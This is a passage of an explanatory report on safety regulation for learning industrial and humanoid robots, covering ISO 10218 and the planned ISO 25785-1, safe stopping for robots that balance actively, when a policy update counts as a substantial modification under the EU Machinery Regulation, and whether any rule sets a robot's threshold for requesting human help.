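The United States has no federal workplace standard specifically for industrial robots. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance also apply. R15.06, the US version of ISO 10218, is voluntary, but inspectors and courts can use such standards as evidence that a hazard was well known. China based its national safety standards for industrial robots, the GB 11291 series, on ISO 10218. Following ISO 10218 therefore gives a manufacturer a good starting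 point in both countries, although the standard covers the safety system and not the quality of a policy's requests.

### Robots that fall over without power

An ordinary stop can end with the motors switched off and brakes holding the arm. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* explains that humanoids, by contrast, keep their balance through continuous active control. If a stop cuts the power while a humanoid is standing, the robot can fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

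Existing standards leave a gap for industrial robots that balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. According to the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial settings. The planned standard ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. Work began in July 2025, and ISO had a committee draft under review in June 2026. The three-year timeline would end in mid-2028, although humanoids already work in factories.

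A humanoid could stop safely by crouching or sitting down before it switches off, but this takes time, and the balance controller has to keep working throughout. If that controller is a learned policy, the safety system is no longer independent of what the robot has learned. Engineers would have to certify the learned controller or add something simpler that can always bring the robot down gently.

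### When an update becomes a substantial modification

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine already in use is a *substantial modification* only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

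Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, including a new assessment of the machine.

If a manufacturer plans weekly policy updates and limits the arm's speed, force and movement space separately from the policy, an update that changes how the robot folds a box would not be a substantial modification. The manufacturer's original risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is meant to evolve.

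Suppose a factory uses its own corrections to retrain the same robot to handle knives, and this retraining is outside the manufacturer's plan. The knives create a new hazard. If the factory has to add a light curtain and connect it to the safety controller, the change probably meets all three conditions. The change probably does not meet all three if a fence already keeps everyone out and no new protection is necessary.

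It is less clear how much a manufacturer can "foresee". A plan that only mentions future learning could cover almost any update, and one that lists every movement would make learning pointless. A subgroup working on the Commission's guide is responsible for the topic of substantial modification, according to IBF Solutions, but the four chapters released so far do not cover it.

The test also does not cover reliability. An update that makes a robot fail more often, like the supermarket humanoid's second round of RECAP, would not count as a substantial modification if it created no new danger to people.

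### Does any rule test the threshold for asking?

The Machinery Regulation does not limit the share of necessary requests for human help that a robot may fail to make. Its duty to alert a remote supervisor specifies neither a detection rate nor a minimum warning time. An outside body would examine a learned monitor only if the monitor performed a safety function, which depends largely on the purpose the manufacturer gives it. The same software could need an outside assessment if it is meant to protect people, but not if it is meant to reduce dropped parcels.

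Manufacturers therefore have a reason to present a monitor as a productivity tool. An assessor could check whether it is only that by repeating the risk assessment on the assumption that the robot never asks for help. If people would no longer be safe, the monitor is functioning as a safety system. If they would still be safe, the company and its customers can decide the threshold for asking for help.
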